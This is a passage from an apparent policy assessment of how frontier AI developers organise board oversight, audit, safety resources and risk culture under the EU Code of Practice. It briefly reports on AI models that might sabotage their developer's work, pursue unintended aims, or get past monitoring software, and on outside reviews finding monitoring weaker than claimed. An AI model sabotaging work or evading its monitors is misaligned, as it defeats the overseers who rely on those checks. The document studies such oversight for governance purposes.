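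*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Anthropic's filing shows who can pause a release, and that investors should ask whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions. They can both be right, because Anthropic's scaling policy gives that power to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

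The best case for treating this as oversight starts from the Code's wording, which defines the job as overseeing processes. A board can do that by reading finished reports, much as an audit committee reads accounts without approving each payment. The directors can question the people who approve launches, order a change in procedure and, ultimately, replace the chief executive. Staying out of individual launch decisions may help them judge the process, because they have no decision of their own to defend.

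The comparison with accounts does not hold for mistakes that cannot be reversed. A company can usually correct a wrong payment. If directors learn a week after a model's release that a biology test was flawed, Anthropic can withdraw the model, but it cannot take back what users have already learned from it. A model that runs only inside the company may pose a danger even before the board receives any report on the model.

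Notifying the board therefore counts as oversight only if directors receive the evidence and objections along with the conclusion, discuss them regularly, and can order changes that executives must carry out. Anthropic meets the first condition unusually well, since the board and the Trust get the internal criticism with every report. Judging whether it meets the other two would require its board minutes and committee rules.

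SaferAI's scores make a similar distinction between board committees and bodies outside the board. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and Naver 90% for having a board committee to oversee risk decisions, and Anthropic 25%. Anthropic scored 75% on a separate criterion, for an additional body outside the board, because of the Trust. These scores do not account for the safety and risk committee. An assessor should not average the scores on the two criteria, because the Code accepts either a board committee or another independent body.

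Anthropic partly met the Code's standard for board oversight at both dates. In July 2025, the board and the Trust received the right documents in time, but no committee was responsible for overseeing risk management, and Anthropic did not need either body's approval. In December 2026, a suitable committee exists, but its duties are unclear, and the company no longer promises to inform directors before it acts.

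### Boards of the larger groups

For Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the first place to look for the oversight role is the charters of the parent company's board committees.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2026 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Met | Met | A committee with a veto over releases |
| Anthropic | Partly met | Partly met | Directors and trustees are informed, but the committee's powers are unclear |
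| Microsoft | Partly met | Partly met | A board committee covers responsible AI in general |
| Google DeepMind | Not shown | Not shown | Internal councils, with no clear task for Alphabet's directors |
| Amazon | Not shown | Not shown | No board committee clearly responsible for frontier AI |
| Meta | Not shown | Not shown | A general risk committee |
| xAI | Not shown | Not shown | No known committee before or after the merger |
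| Mistral | Not shown | Not shown | No public framework |

Microsoft has the clearest link of the four. Its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees the company's work on responsible AI. But "responsible AI" also covers fairness, privacy and many everyday products, so the committee could spend a year on those without discussing whether a model helps someone make a weapon. Microsoft could close this gap by requiring the executives who decide on its advanced models to report serious test results to the committee.

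At Alphabet, Google's parent, the audit and compliance committee comes closest to providing board oversight of AI risk. In 2024 a shareholder proposed adding AI to the committee's charter, but the board opposed the change and shareholders voted it down. The proposal suggests that the charter did not mention AI explicitly at the time, though the committee may well have discussed AI among the company's general risks. Google DeepMind's three councils, which its framework named until September 2025, are a weak substitute for directors because their members are employees, who would have trouble overruling the executives who decide on their careers.

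Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal for a separate board committee on AI in the same year. Check 3 requires a company to assign oversight of systemic risk to someone, but an existing committee can take it on. A general remit for risk is weak evidence that a company has assigned it.

Meta's board has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, which raises the same doubt. Even a committee with a specific mandate would face an unusual obstacle, because Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive and controls most shareholder votes. He could replace directors who blocked a model he wanted to release.

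xAI's position became harder to assess when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took it over in February 2026. Oversight of xAI's models now probably lies with SpaceX's directors, who also have to watch over rockets and a satellite network. That could be an advantage, since a company that launches astronauts has experience of stopping a launch when an engineer objects. But those habits will reach xAI only if a committee has the task of looking at its models, and Musk, who runs SpaceX and controls it, would have to accept the committee's decision.

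## Internal audit and outside assurance

Directors learn most of what they know about risk management from the executives who run it. Assurance, the subject of check 6, gives them another source. Someone who did not do the work examines it and tells the board whether it is adequate.

The monitoring executive can't do this job well because she helps conduct the risk assessments and would be judging her own work. An auditor also examines her work, for instance whether she saw the test results in time to object.

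### Four activities that companies call audit

AI companies use "audit" and similar words for at least four activities. If a company believes its models are safe to use internally because monitoring software catches any that misbehave, each activity could uncover a different problem.

| Activity | What it examines | What it might find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security audit | Whether controls protect models, data and computer systems | A former engineer can still copy the model |
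| Procedure check | Whether the company did what its policy promised | Staff skipped two of the monthly monitoring reports |
| Outside model test | What a model can do and whether its safeguards hold | The model can get past the software |
| Adequacy review | Whether the whole process would detect and limit serious risks | Nobody has measured how much the software misses, and the board doesn't know |

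Only an adequacy review fully meets Measure 8.1 of the Code, which calls for assurance about whether the company's processes are adequate. The other three can supply evidence for an adequacy review. A procedure check alone is not enough, because a company can get a perfect result by following a bad procedure exactly.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's clearest promises are about security. Its governance framework lists SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor tests whether controls worked over several months, and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Neither would show whether OpenAI was right to conclude that a model gives little help to someone building a weapon.

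OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from independent evaluators for model tests. The closest thing it has to an adequacy review is a yearly assessment of whether its framework is still good enough, which OpenAI carries out itself. The framework does not mention an internal audit department.

Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for audits of its security programme, including checks on a sample of controls. According to the Future of Life Institute, the findings went to management, whereas under the Code assurance should reach the board. The policy also committed Anthropic to a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. The current version keeps that review and specifies that it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Since February 2026, the policy has also provided for outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and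 these reviews are much closer to what the Code calls for.

The other developers promised less in 2025. Google mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard. Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention internal or external audit, although xAI intended to give outside reviewers information about how well it followed its framework. Meta argued that releasing its models openly would let outside experts assess them. Open release helps outsiders test a model, but they cannot learn from the downloaded model how the company decided to release it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote at the end of July 2025 that Meta would be careful about which models it released openly.

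Companies sometimes allow more scrutiny than they have promised. In the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The exercise combined model tests with some review of the companies' safeguards. Taking part in the pilot does not oblige the companies to repeat it.

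| Company | Security audit | Procedure check | Outside model tests | Adequacy review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Audits of the security programme (2025 policy) | Yearly, by a third party | Several outside evaluators | Outside reviews of Risk Reports, compulsory in some cases |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 | Its own legal and compliance reviews | Optional, plus METR's pilot | Its own yearly assessment of the framework |
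| Google DeepMind | Auditing as an example of a safeguard | None found | METR's pilot | None found |
| Meta (2025 framework) | None | None | Tests of openly released models | None |
| xAI (2025 framework) | None | Information for outside reviewers | Benchmark results for outside reviewers | None |

Judging by SaferAI's scores, the frameworks rarely mention internal audit. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0%, Anthropic and G42 each scored 25%, and Microsoft scored highest with 50%. The top scores for external audit were higher, with 90% for G42, 75% for Anthropic and 50% for OpenAI. But a company can score well on external audit without promising an adequacy review. Anthropic's 75%, for example, is for its 2025 policy, which predates its reviews of Risk Reports.

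On check 6, Anthropic gets "partly met" at both dates, with much better evidence in December 2026. Outsiders now review its risk assessments, but its policy makes no person or committee responsible for giving the board assurance. Microsoft also gets "partly met", because its framework gives internal audit some role. OpenAI and Google DeepMind get "not shown" at both dates, and Meta and xAI get "not shown" for 2025. OpenAI's security audits and compliance reviews could support an assurance role, but its public documents do not give that role to anyone.

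### The case for an internal audit department

Schuett argues that developers of the most advanced models need an internal audit function because the usual warning signs may not appear in time. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably and go undetected. Once a model is in use, it can spread quickly, and the developer may struggle to prevent harm. The risks are also inherently hard to assess, and developers do not seem to follow best practice in managing them. The board therefore needs someone whose job is to look for weak processes before they lead to accidents.

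Unlike an outside reviewer, an internal audit department is there all year, so it can follow a decision from the first test result to the release, and it can see confidential material without a new contract each time. It can also coordinate the company's other checks. If a security firm, a law firm and a model evaluator each examine one part of the company, an internal auditor can notice that nobody has examined the connections between those parts.

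Auditors need salaries, computing power and researchers' time, and Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction. Cost is a weak reason for the largest developers to have no auditors at all, since a small team would cost very little compared with training a model. It is a stronger reason for small companies, which the Code already allows to rely on periodic assessments by their boards.

Scarce expertise is a more serious problem. The benefits of internal audit depend on whether individual auditors can recognise an ineffective practice, and few people can tell whether a test would have revealed a model's dangerous abilities. Most of these people already work for AI companies or the organisations that evaluate them. If a company moves its best evaluator into audit, its evaluations may get worse.

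However, much of the work does not require that skill. An experienced bank auditor could check whether bad results reached the people who approved a release, whether anyone recorded the objections, and whether the company fixed the problems it had promised to fix. The department could borrow outside specialists for the technical questions. Gomez and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between security and independence, because outsiders are more independent but each one is another person with access to the company's secrets. The frequency of audits involves a similar trade-off, since a yearly audit could miss several generations of models, while constant audits would slow everyone down.

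Management can also ignore internal auditors who are right, as it did at Barings when they warned about Nick Leeson. An AI company's head of audit therefore needs direct access to the board, which should also control that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. Otherwise, senior management could capture the department by choosing a head who is unlikely to challenge its decisions.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

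Anthropic has the most detailed public rules for an outside adequacy review. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must get one when a Risk Report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must have concluded that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has become about twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research.
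- It is "significantly redacted". The public version must leave out so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

The redaction condition makes sense, because anyone can review a report that Anthropic publishes in full. The capability condition is very demanding. A model that gave serious help with biological weapons would not trigger a compulsory review unless it also met the test for automated research. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has met that test, though the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

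The Trust can also request a review at any time, even if neither condition applies. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not yet done so. This power could matter a good deal because it does not depend on the executives whose work the reviewers would examine.

When Anthropic chooses reviewers, it consults the board and needs the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have family or romantic relationships with Anthropic staff or live with them. Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, so it would rule out a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on work for AI companies.

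Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with redactions only for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the report's information and reasoning, explain where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce risk, and judge whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. They must protect confidential information, but Anthropic cannot otherwise restrict what they publish.

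The weakness of the outside review is its timing. The board normally receives a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it, so the outside opinion could arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic intends to work towards completing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. An earlier review would be much more useful as assurance, because directors could draw on an independent opinion when questioning the executives.

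### What METR found in October 2026

Anthropic had begun such reviews before it adopted these rules. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) alongside two reviews, one by others at Anthropic and one by METR. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

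METR's later reviews were often critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) questioned the strength of the reasoning in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and disagreed mainly with its assessment of the model's alignment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in both cases, so the reviews at least influenced what Anthropic wrote.

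In October, METR reviewed the part of the August Risk Report on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm that other kinds of misalignment might cause. It concluded that the risk as of July was low. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which an assessor should not count as independent because the report assesses Claude models.

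Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability is a less reassuring reason because it weakens as models become more capable.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence implied. The doubt about detection is probably the most important finding for a board, because the next report could be just as reassuring even if the risk had grown.

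METR described this review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, so they could find flaws in Anthropic's argument but were unlikely to discover facts that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments. Even so, a veto conflicts with Anthropic's own rules for a compulsory review.

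METR had much better access for its next reviews. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This threshold may be lower than the one that triggers a compulsory review, but the disagreement shows why it matters that Anthropic alone decides when its models have become "highly capable".

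The public did not learn much more as a result of better access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Concern about helping other developers is no reason to withhold the evidence from directors, and the AI Office could ask whether they received METR's findings in full.

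### Whether METR can act as an auditor

On 15 October, five days before METR published its misalignment review, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in Anthropic and not to depend on it financially.

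In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month earlier, Gyges (2026) doubted that it is, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated a client's staff would usually have to step aside.

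Anthropic's rules for compulsory reviews exclude people with those ties, but not friends or people who share an office building. In a small field, excluding friends might leave no qualified reviewers. It would be more practical to require reviewers to disclose these connections and to have a second organisation repeat the most important parts of their work.

The objection about authority is strongest against Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and the bank cannot remove them. But the Code does not require assurance providers to have the power to stop a model, and internal auditors do not have it either. An auditor needs access to the evidence and must be able to report directly to the board, so METR could support the assurance role if it reported to Anthropic's safety and risk committee and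 only the directors could end its access.

Independence would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without an equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use, an AI auditor often has to decide what the standard should be.

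This is a good reason to distrust any certificate that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to assurance under Measure 8.1, because an auditor can usefully tell the board that nobody knows how to measure a risk and that management is relying on judgement. METR did roughly this in its October review.

### The White House deadlines

Outside audit may soon become more common. In September 2026, the large US developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

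If the six companies meet the deadlines, Meta and xAI will probably gain the most, since their 2025 frameworks did not mention audit. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral are not among the six.

How far this would satisfy check 6 depends on what the auditors examine. A company could hire a firm for another security audit and say it had kept its promise, but that would not meet the check. Internal safety teams would not meet it either, because testing models and designing safeguards is the work that an auditor should examine. A company would come close to meeting the check if it asked the auditor to judge whether its management of systemic risk is adequate, had the auditor report to a board committee, and made one person responsible for following up the findings.

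The January standards could help with Cotra's problem by giving auditors a benchmark for companies. They would be most useful if they covered how a company makes decisions about risk as well as how it protects its systems. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an assessor should check the terms of each contract and whether the company revises them in February.

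## Resources and risk culture

A company can fill all four roles in Measure 8.1 and still give the people in them too few resources to do their jobs. Companies publish much less about resources (Measure 8.2) and risk culture (Measure 8.3) than about committees and officers.

### What would show that resources are adequate

Measure 8.2 sets no amounts, but Appendix 3.4 of the Code describes in some detail what model evaluation teams need. Their members need expertise, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. The teams need access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, as well as past test results and relevant training data. They also need enough computing power to run long tests, repeat them and run several at once.

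The appendix adds time to the resources listed in Measure 8.2. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and evaluation methods, so a team with ample computing power can still be under-resourced if it has only four days before launch.

The same approach works for the other roles, although a board committee needs advisers more than it needs chips.

| Resource | What a company could publish | What the AI Office could request |
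| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Full-time staff in each role, and how the number has changed as research has grown | Vacancies and refused hiring requests |
| Money | The budget for each role | Budget requests that executives cut |
| Information | Which reports each role receives, and when | Records of when test results reached each person |
| Computing power | Chip-hours used for safety work, as a share of the company's total | Refused or delayed requests for chips |

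Refused requests for resources are probably the most useful evidence of whether a risk team has enough. A budget of $50 million could be ample or far too small, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing what the team asked for and what work it had to drop.

For the same reason, directors who approve only a total budget oversee very little (check 7). They also need to know which large requests executives turned down, and to see safety spending next to commercial spending, because the two compete. In the nuclear industry, the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Application of the Management System for Facilities and Activities* similarly recommends a single management system for all of an organisation's goals, including safety and economic ones.

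### What the companies disclose

Anthropic assigns responsibility for allocating resources most clearly. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries out its policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources", and had the same task in July 2025. But the Code gives this responsibility to the management bodies, and Anthropic's officer need not belong to one. An officer who also directs research could be deciding whether scarce chips go to safety tests or to the next model. Check 7 is "partly met" at both dates.

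Anthropic's policy also includes a plan to "resource and complete" ambitious security research projects if its models can automate AI research. The policy does not specify a budget or headcount for this plan. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but says the goals are not hard commitments.

The section on responsibility in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not mention staff, money or computing power. The only passage on resources is about information security, where OpenAI takes "a risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively", a description that could apply to almost any company's security department. All seven companies, including OpenAI, get "not shown" on check 7 at both dates.

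AI companies rarely disclose how many people work on safety. In a comparison of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute gives a number only for Z.ai, a Chinese developer with 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on safety. They work in three teams, for evaluation, safety and post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training). Z.ai preferred not to disclose what each team does, and post-training also makes models more useful, so some of these staff may spend much of their time on ordinary product work.

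The same comparison lists several safety teams at Anthropic but not their sizes. The best place to look for more numbers is the institute's company survey, whose December 2025 edition had nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. A safety headcount is most useful alongside the number of researchers building models, since thirty safety staff is a much larger commitment for a company of 200 than for one of 5,000.

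Information is the only resource that any of the frameworks document well. Anthropic and OpenAI both specify who receives their risk assessments, and they get "partly met" on check 8 at both dates solely for that. The other companies get "not shown".

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made a much more specific promise about resources than any in today's frameworks. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

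OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and then left for Anthropic, said that OpenAI had neglected safety for years and given its computing power and other resources to product teams, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese account of the turmoil in AI companies' safety teams. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to getting 20%.

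It is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise to give the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The promise covered four years, so OpenAI could have delivered most of the computing power at the end. If OpenAI's capacity had grown tenfold after July 2023, the promised amount would have been only 2% of the new total, and OpenAI would still have kept its word by providing it. The promise also left unclear which work counted. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

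For the board to be able to check a promise of resources, the company would have to state it in a unit, such as chip-hours per quarter, and tie it to a base that grows with the company. Someone outside the research department would have to do the counting and report the result to the directors, along with any refused requests. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would be the natural body to receive the report.

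This episode predates the Code, so it doesn't affect the verdicts on OpenAI, but it shows why an assessor should give little credit for a percentage without a definition.

### Why documents are poor evidence of culture

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the coolant. The US regulator had regarded the operator as a good performer. Investigators later found that managers had put production ahead of safety, which nobody could have learned from the plant's written policies.

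Culture is mostly what people do when a rule is inconvenient, so behaviour is the best evidence of it. A framework describes what a company wants to be true. SaferAI's scores for risk culture show how little an assessor can learn from frameworks alone. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA 75%, Anthropic and xAI 50% each, and eight of the twelve companies 10% or less.

NVIDIA earned its score by describing safety drills, interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk, and risk-aware habits in daily work. These would be good evidence if an outsider could confirm that the drills take place. Anthropic's 50% was for compulsory training in information security, and xAI's was for a possible survey of employees' views on where AI is heading. Neither is much evidence of whether staff take a balanced approach to systemic risk.

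The Code's indicators are more useful because an assessor can look for each one. Several have a long history in banking. The Financial Stability Board's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), a consultation draft for bank supervisors, also started with tone from the top, then covered accountability, challenge and incentives.

| Indicator | Best public evidence | Verdict for that company, December 2026 | Little or no public evidence |
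| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone from the top (check 10) | Anthropic | Partly met | Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral |
| Room to challenge decisions (check 11) | Anthropic | Met | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral |
| Incentives and independence (check 12) | None | Not shown | All eight companies |
| Anonymous staff surveys (check 13) | None | Not shown | All eight companies |
| Channels that staff use (check 14) | Anthropic | Partly met | Amazon, Meta, Mistral |

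### Tone from the top

The Code says leaders can set the tone by, for example, explaining the framework to their staff. On tone, SaferAI gave Anthropic, Amazon, G42 and xAI 50% each, and Google DeepMind and Meta 10% each. xAI's score rested partly on its statement that it "seriously considers safety and security", but the company released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share.

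A decision to accept a commercial loss for the sake of safety is better evidence of risk culture. Employees saw Dario Amodei make one when he delayed training Anthropic's latest model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also shares its Risk Reports, with light redactions, with all staff who have regular clearance. But it has not described how its leaders explain the policy inside the company, so check 10 is only "partly met". Anthropic gets the same verdict for July 2025, on weaker evidence. OpenAI gets "not shown" for both dates.

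### Room to challenge decisions

In July 2025, SaferAI gave OpenAI 50% on this indicator, higher than Anthropic and equal to G42 and NVIDIA, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can challenge management. Employees can also read summaries of the group's test results and recommendations, subject to confidentiality limits. But leadership can make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI gets "partly met" at both dates.

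Anthropic scored 25% because its 2025 policy left much of the internal criticism to the company's discretion. The current policy makes criticism a regular step before the approvers decide. Anthropic also published its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk together with a review by other employees, which is evidence that such criticism happens in practice. This is enough to move the company from "partly met" to "met", though it doesn't mean that the critics' views prevail.

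Public dissent is harder to interpret. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that in February 2026 safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within about a week of each other and warned publicly of the risks. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described prominent researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies. Employees who pressure their bosses openly are presumably not very afraid of them, which is a good sign, but they may also have tried internal routes first without success. An assessor would need to know what they asked for, whom they asked and what answer they got.

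### Incentives and independence

Pay is the most obvious incentive, but none of the eight companies appears to have published a rule linking its risk staff's pay to the quality of their work on systemic risk. The closest precedent is at Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, told a committee of the US Congress in June 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of top executives' bonuses. That policy covers all of Microsoft's products and does not specifically address the pay of people who test AI models.

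Shares may matter more than bonuses, because employees of AI companies often hold stock that a successful launch can make more valuable. Finding a serious problem the day before a release may therefore cost an evaluator money. Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to hold no equity for a similar reason, but the governance section of its policy has no rule about the pay or shares of its own risk staff.

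EU banking law requires banks to pay risk and compliance staff according to their own objectives, independently of the results of the business they oversee. An AI company could set safety staff's bonuses and promotions the same way and still let everyone keep their stock. This would be more practical than banning safety staff from owning shares, which would be a mistake because they would earn less than the colleagues whose work they check and many would leave.

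Independence also depends on whom the safety teams report to, and at OpenAI this has changed repeatedly. 苗 gives the sequence:

- In September 2024, a few months after dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI created a smaller group called Mission Alignment under Joshua Achiam.
- In February 2026 it disbanded that group and moved its six members into research and product teams.
- In July 2026 Achiam left, as did Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Heidecke was the sixth senior safety figure to go in two years.
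- Mark Chen, the chief research officer, then announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously the head of alignment, as vice president for research and safety.

Chen's reason was that safety staff would join important decisions about models, products and launches earlier and more directly. This is reasonable, because a separate safety department can easily end up reviewing a model after everyone else has committed to the launch date, and people who work beside the researchers hear about problems sooner.

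But the change brings the people who assess risk closer to the people who create it. If the heads of safety systems and preparedness now report through research, the case for treating them as monitors under check 5 is also weaker. Chen acknowledged that OpenAI was training models much faster, that release cycles had become much shorter, and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever. Shorter cycles make it harder to allow the 20 business days in Appendix 3.4.

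OpenAI could keep the new structure and still protect evaluators' independence, for instance by letting them send results directly to the board's safety committee and giving someone outside research a say in their promotions. Without evidence of such safeguards, check 12 is "not shown", because one reorganisation isn't enough for "contradicted". Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been rearranging their safety teams, so an assessor should ask every company for a current organisation chart.

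### What staff surveys measure

Nuclear operators and aviation organisations have used safety-culture surveys for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency looks for five characteristics: people recognise safety as a value, leadership for safety is clear, accountability for safety is clear, safety is part of every activity, and the organisation learns. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has surveyed controllers and engineers on topics including management's commitment to safety, incident reporting, and whether they have enough staff and the right equipment. The question about staff and equipment would also help with Measure 8.2.

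These surveys typically ask staff how far they agree with various statements, and researchers then use interviews or workshops to find out why staff answered as they did. The differences between groups are often more informative than the average. If 90% of managers and 50% of engineers believe that anyone can stop unsafe work, the company has a problem that an average of 70% would not show.

A survey measures what people believe and are willing to admit, so a good result does not prove that a company is safe. Staff who doubt that a survey is anonymous will answer cautiously or not at all. This is a problem at AI companies because the relevant teams can be very small. Z.ai, for example, has 20 to 30 safety staff in three teams, so a manager could probably guess who wrote an angry reply.

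No major AI developer appears to have published results from a survey of this kind. xAI's possible survey would ask employees to predict developments in AI, which might help the company anticipate risks but would not show whether employees are afraid to report them. NVIDIA's interviews come closer, but interviews are not anonymous. Check 13 is therefore "not shown" for all eight companies at both dates.

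Banks also find risk culture hard to measure. Marlin's *Risk culture survey* analyses an undated survey of banks by Risk.net and Catalyst, in which fewer than 30% of respondents thought that their employer measured risk culture well. Nearly three-quarters said that the risk department was accountable for culture, and only a third said that the business lines were. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by surveying its safety teams but not the researchers who build the models.

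A company could run a useful first survey at little cost by asking all technical staff the three questions in check 13. It should publish the response rate and the exact wording of the questions, and report the answers of research and safety staff separately where the groups are large enough.

### Whether staff use the channels

Check 14 depends on how many reports staff make and what the company does about them, because a reporting channel can seem well designed and still receive no reports. No company in this comparison appears to publish this information regularly.

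Anthropic comes closest to meeting this criterion. It promises to investigate each report of a possible breach of its policy promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document what it found. Its board gets quarterly updates on these reports, so the company already has figures on how often staff make them. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports under its Raising Concerns Policy. The two companies are rated "partly met" at both dates because they have promised to act on reports but have not shown how often staff make them.

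Whether a company can act on a report depends partly on who can open an investigation and what technical help they can get. In replies that the Future of Life Institute collected for its July 2025 edition, OpenAI said that the staff who handle reports could open an investigation themselves, even into senior management, and could consult the company's AI experts in confidence. At xAI, these staff needed management's approval to open an investigation and had no arrangement for getting technical help, which would make it hard to investigate a report that a dangerous-capability test was badly designed. Neither company had set deadlines for acknowledging or resolving reports. xAI gets a rating of "not shown".

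A year with no reports could mean that nothing went wrong, or that nobody trusts the channel. The aviation industry treats a steady flow of reports as healthy, and NASA's confidential reporting system for US aviation receives roughly 100,000 a year, mostly about events that hurt nobody. At an AI company with several thousand employees, no reports in a year should cause more worry than forty reports. Anthropic could publish the yearly total from its board updates, along with the share of reports it confirmed, without identifying anyone.

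## Protection for people who report risks

Employees are unlikely to use even a well-designed reporting channel if they expect to lose their jobs for it. The last two indicators in Measure 8.3 address this. Check 15 is whether the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find. Check 16 is whether it avoids retaliating against people who report systemic risks.

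Both are only examples of a healthy risk culture, so a signatory that dismissed an evaluator for contacting the AI Office would not automatically breach the Code. It would, however, struggle to show that it had promoted one. Employees who want to go to court have to rely on other laws, which do not cover some of the most relevant people.

### What the non-retaliation indicator covers

In the text that Zacherl reproduces, the indicator's definition of retaliation includes "any direct or indirect detrimental action", such as dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations or a hostile workplace. Including legal action matters for former employees, because a company can no longer dismiss them but can still sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

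The indicator also protects "any person" who acquired the information through work for the company, including contractors and former employees. It is more restrictive about who receives it. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a test for help with biological weapons could not have detected a dangerous model, and that her company released the model anyway.

The indicator protects her if she tells the AI Office. It mentions only "competent authorities", but the AI Office supervises these models, so excluding it would make little sense. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, takes the phrase to mean oversight authorities in general. A lawyer could object that other parts of the Code name the AI Office separately from national authorities.

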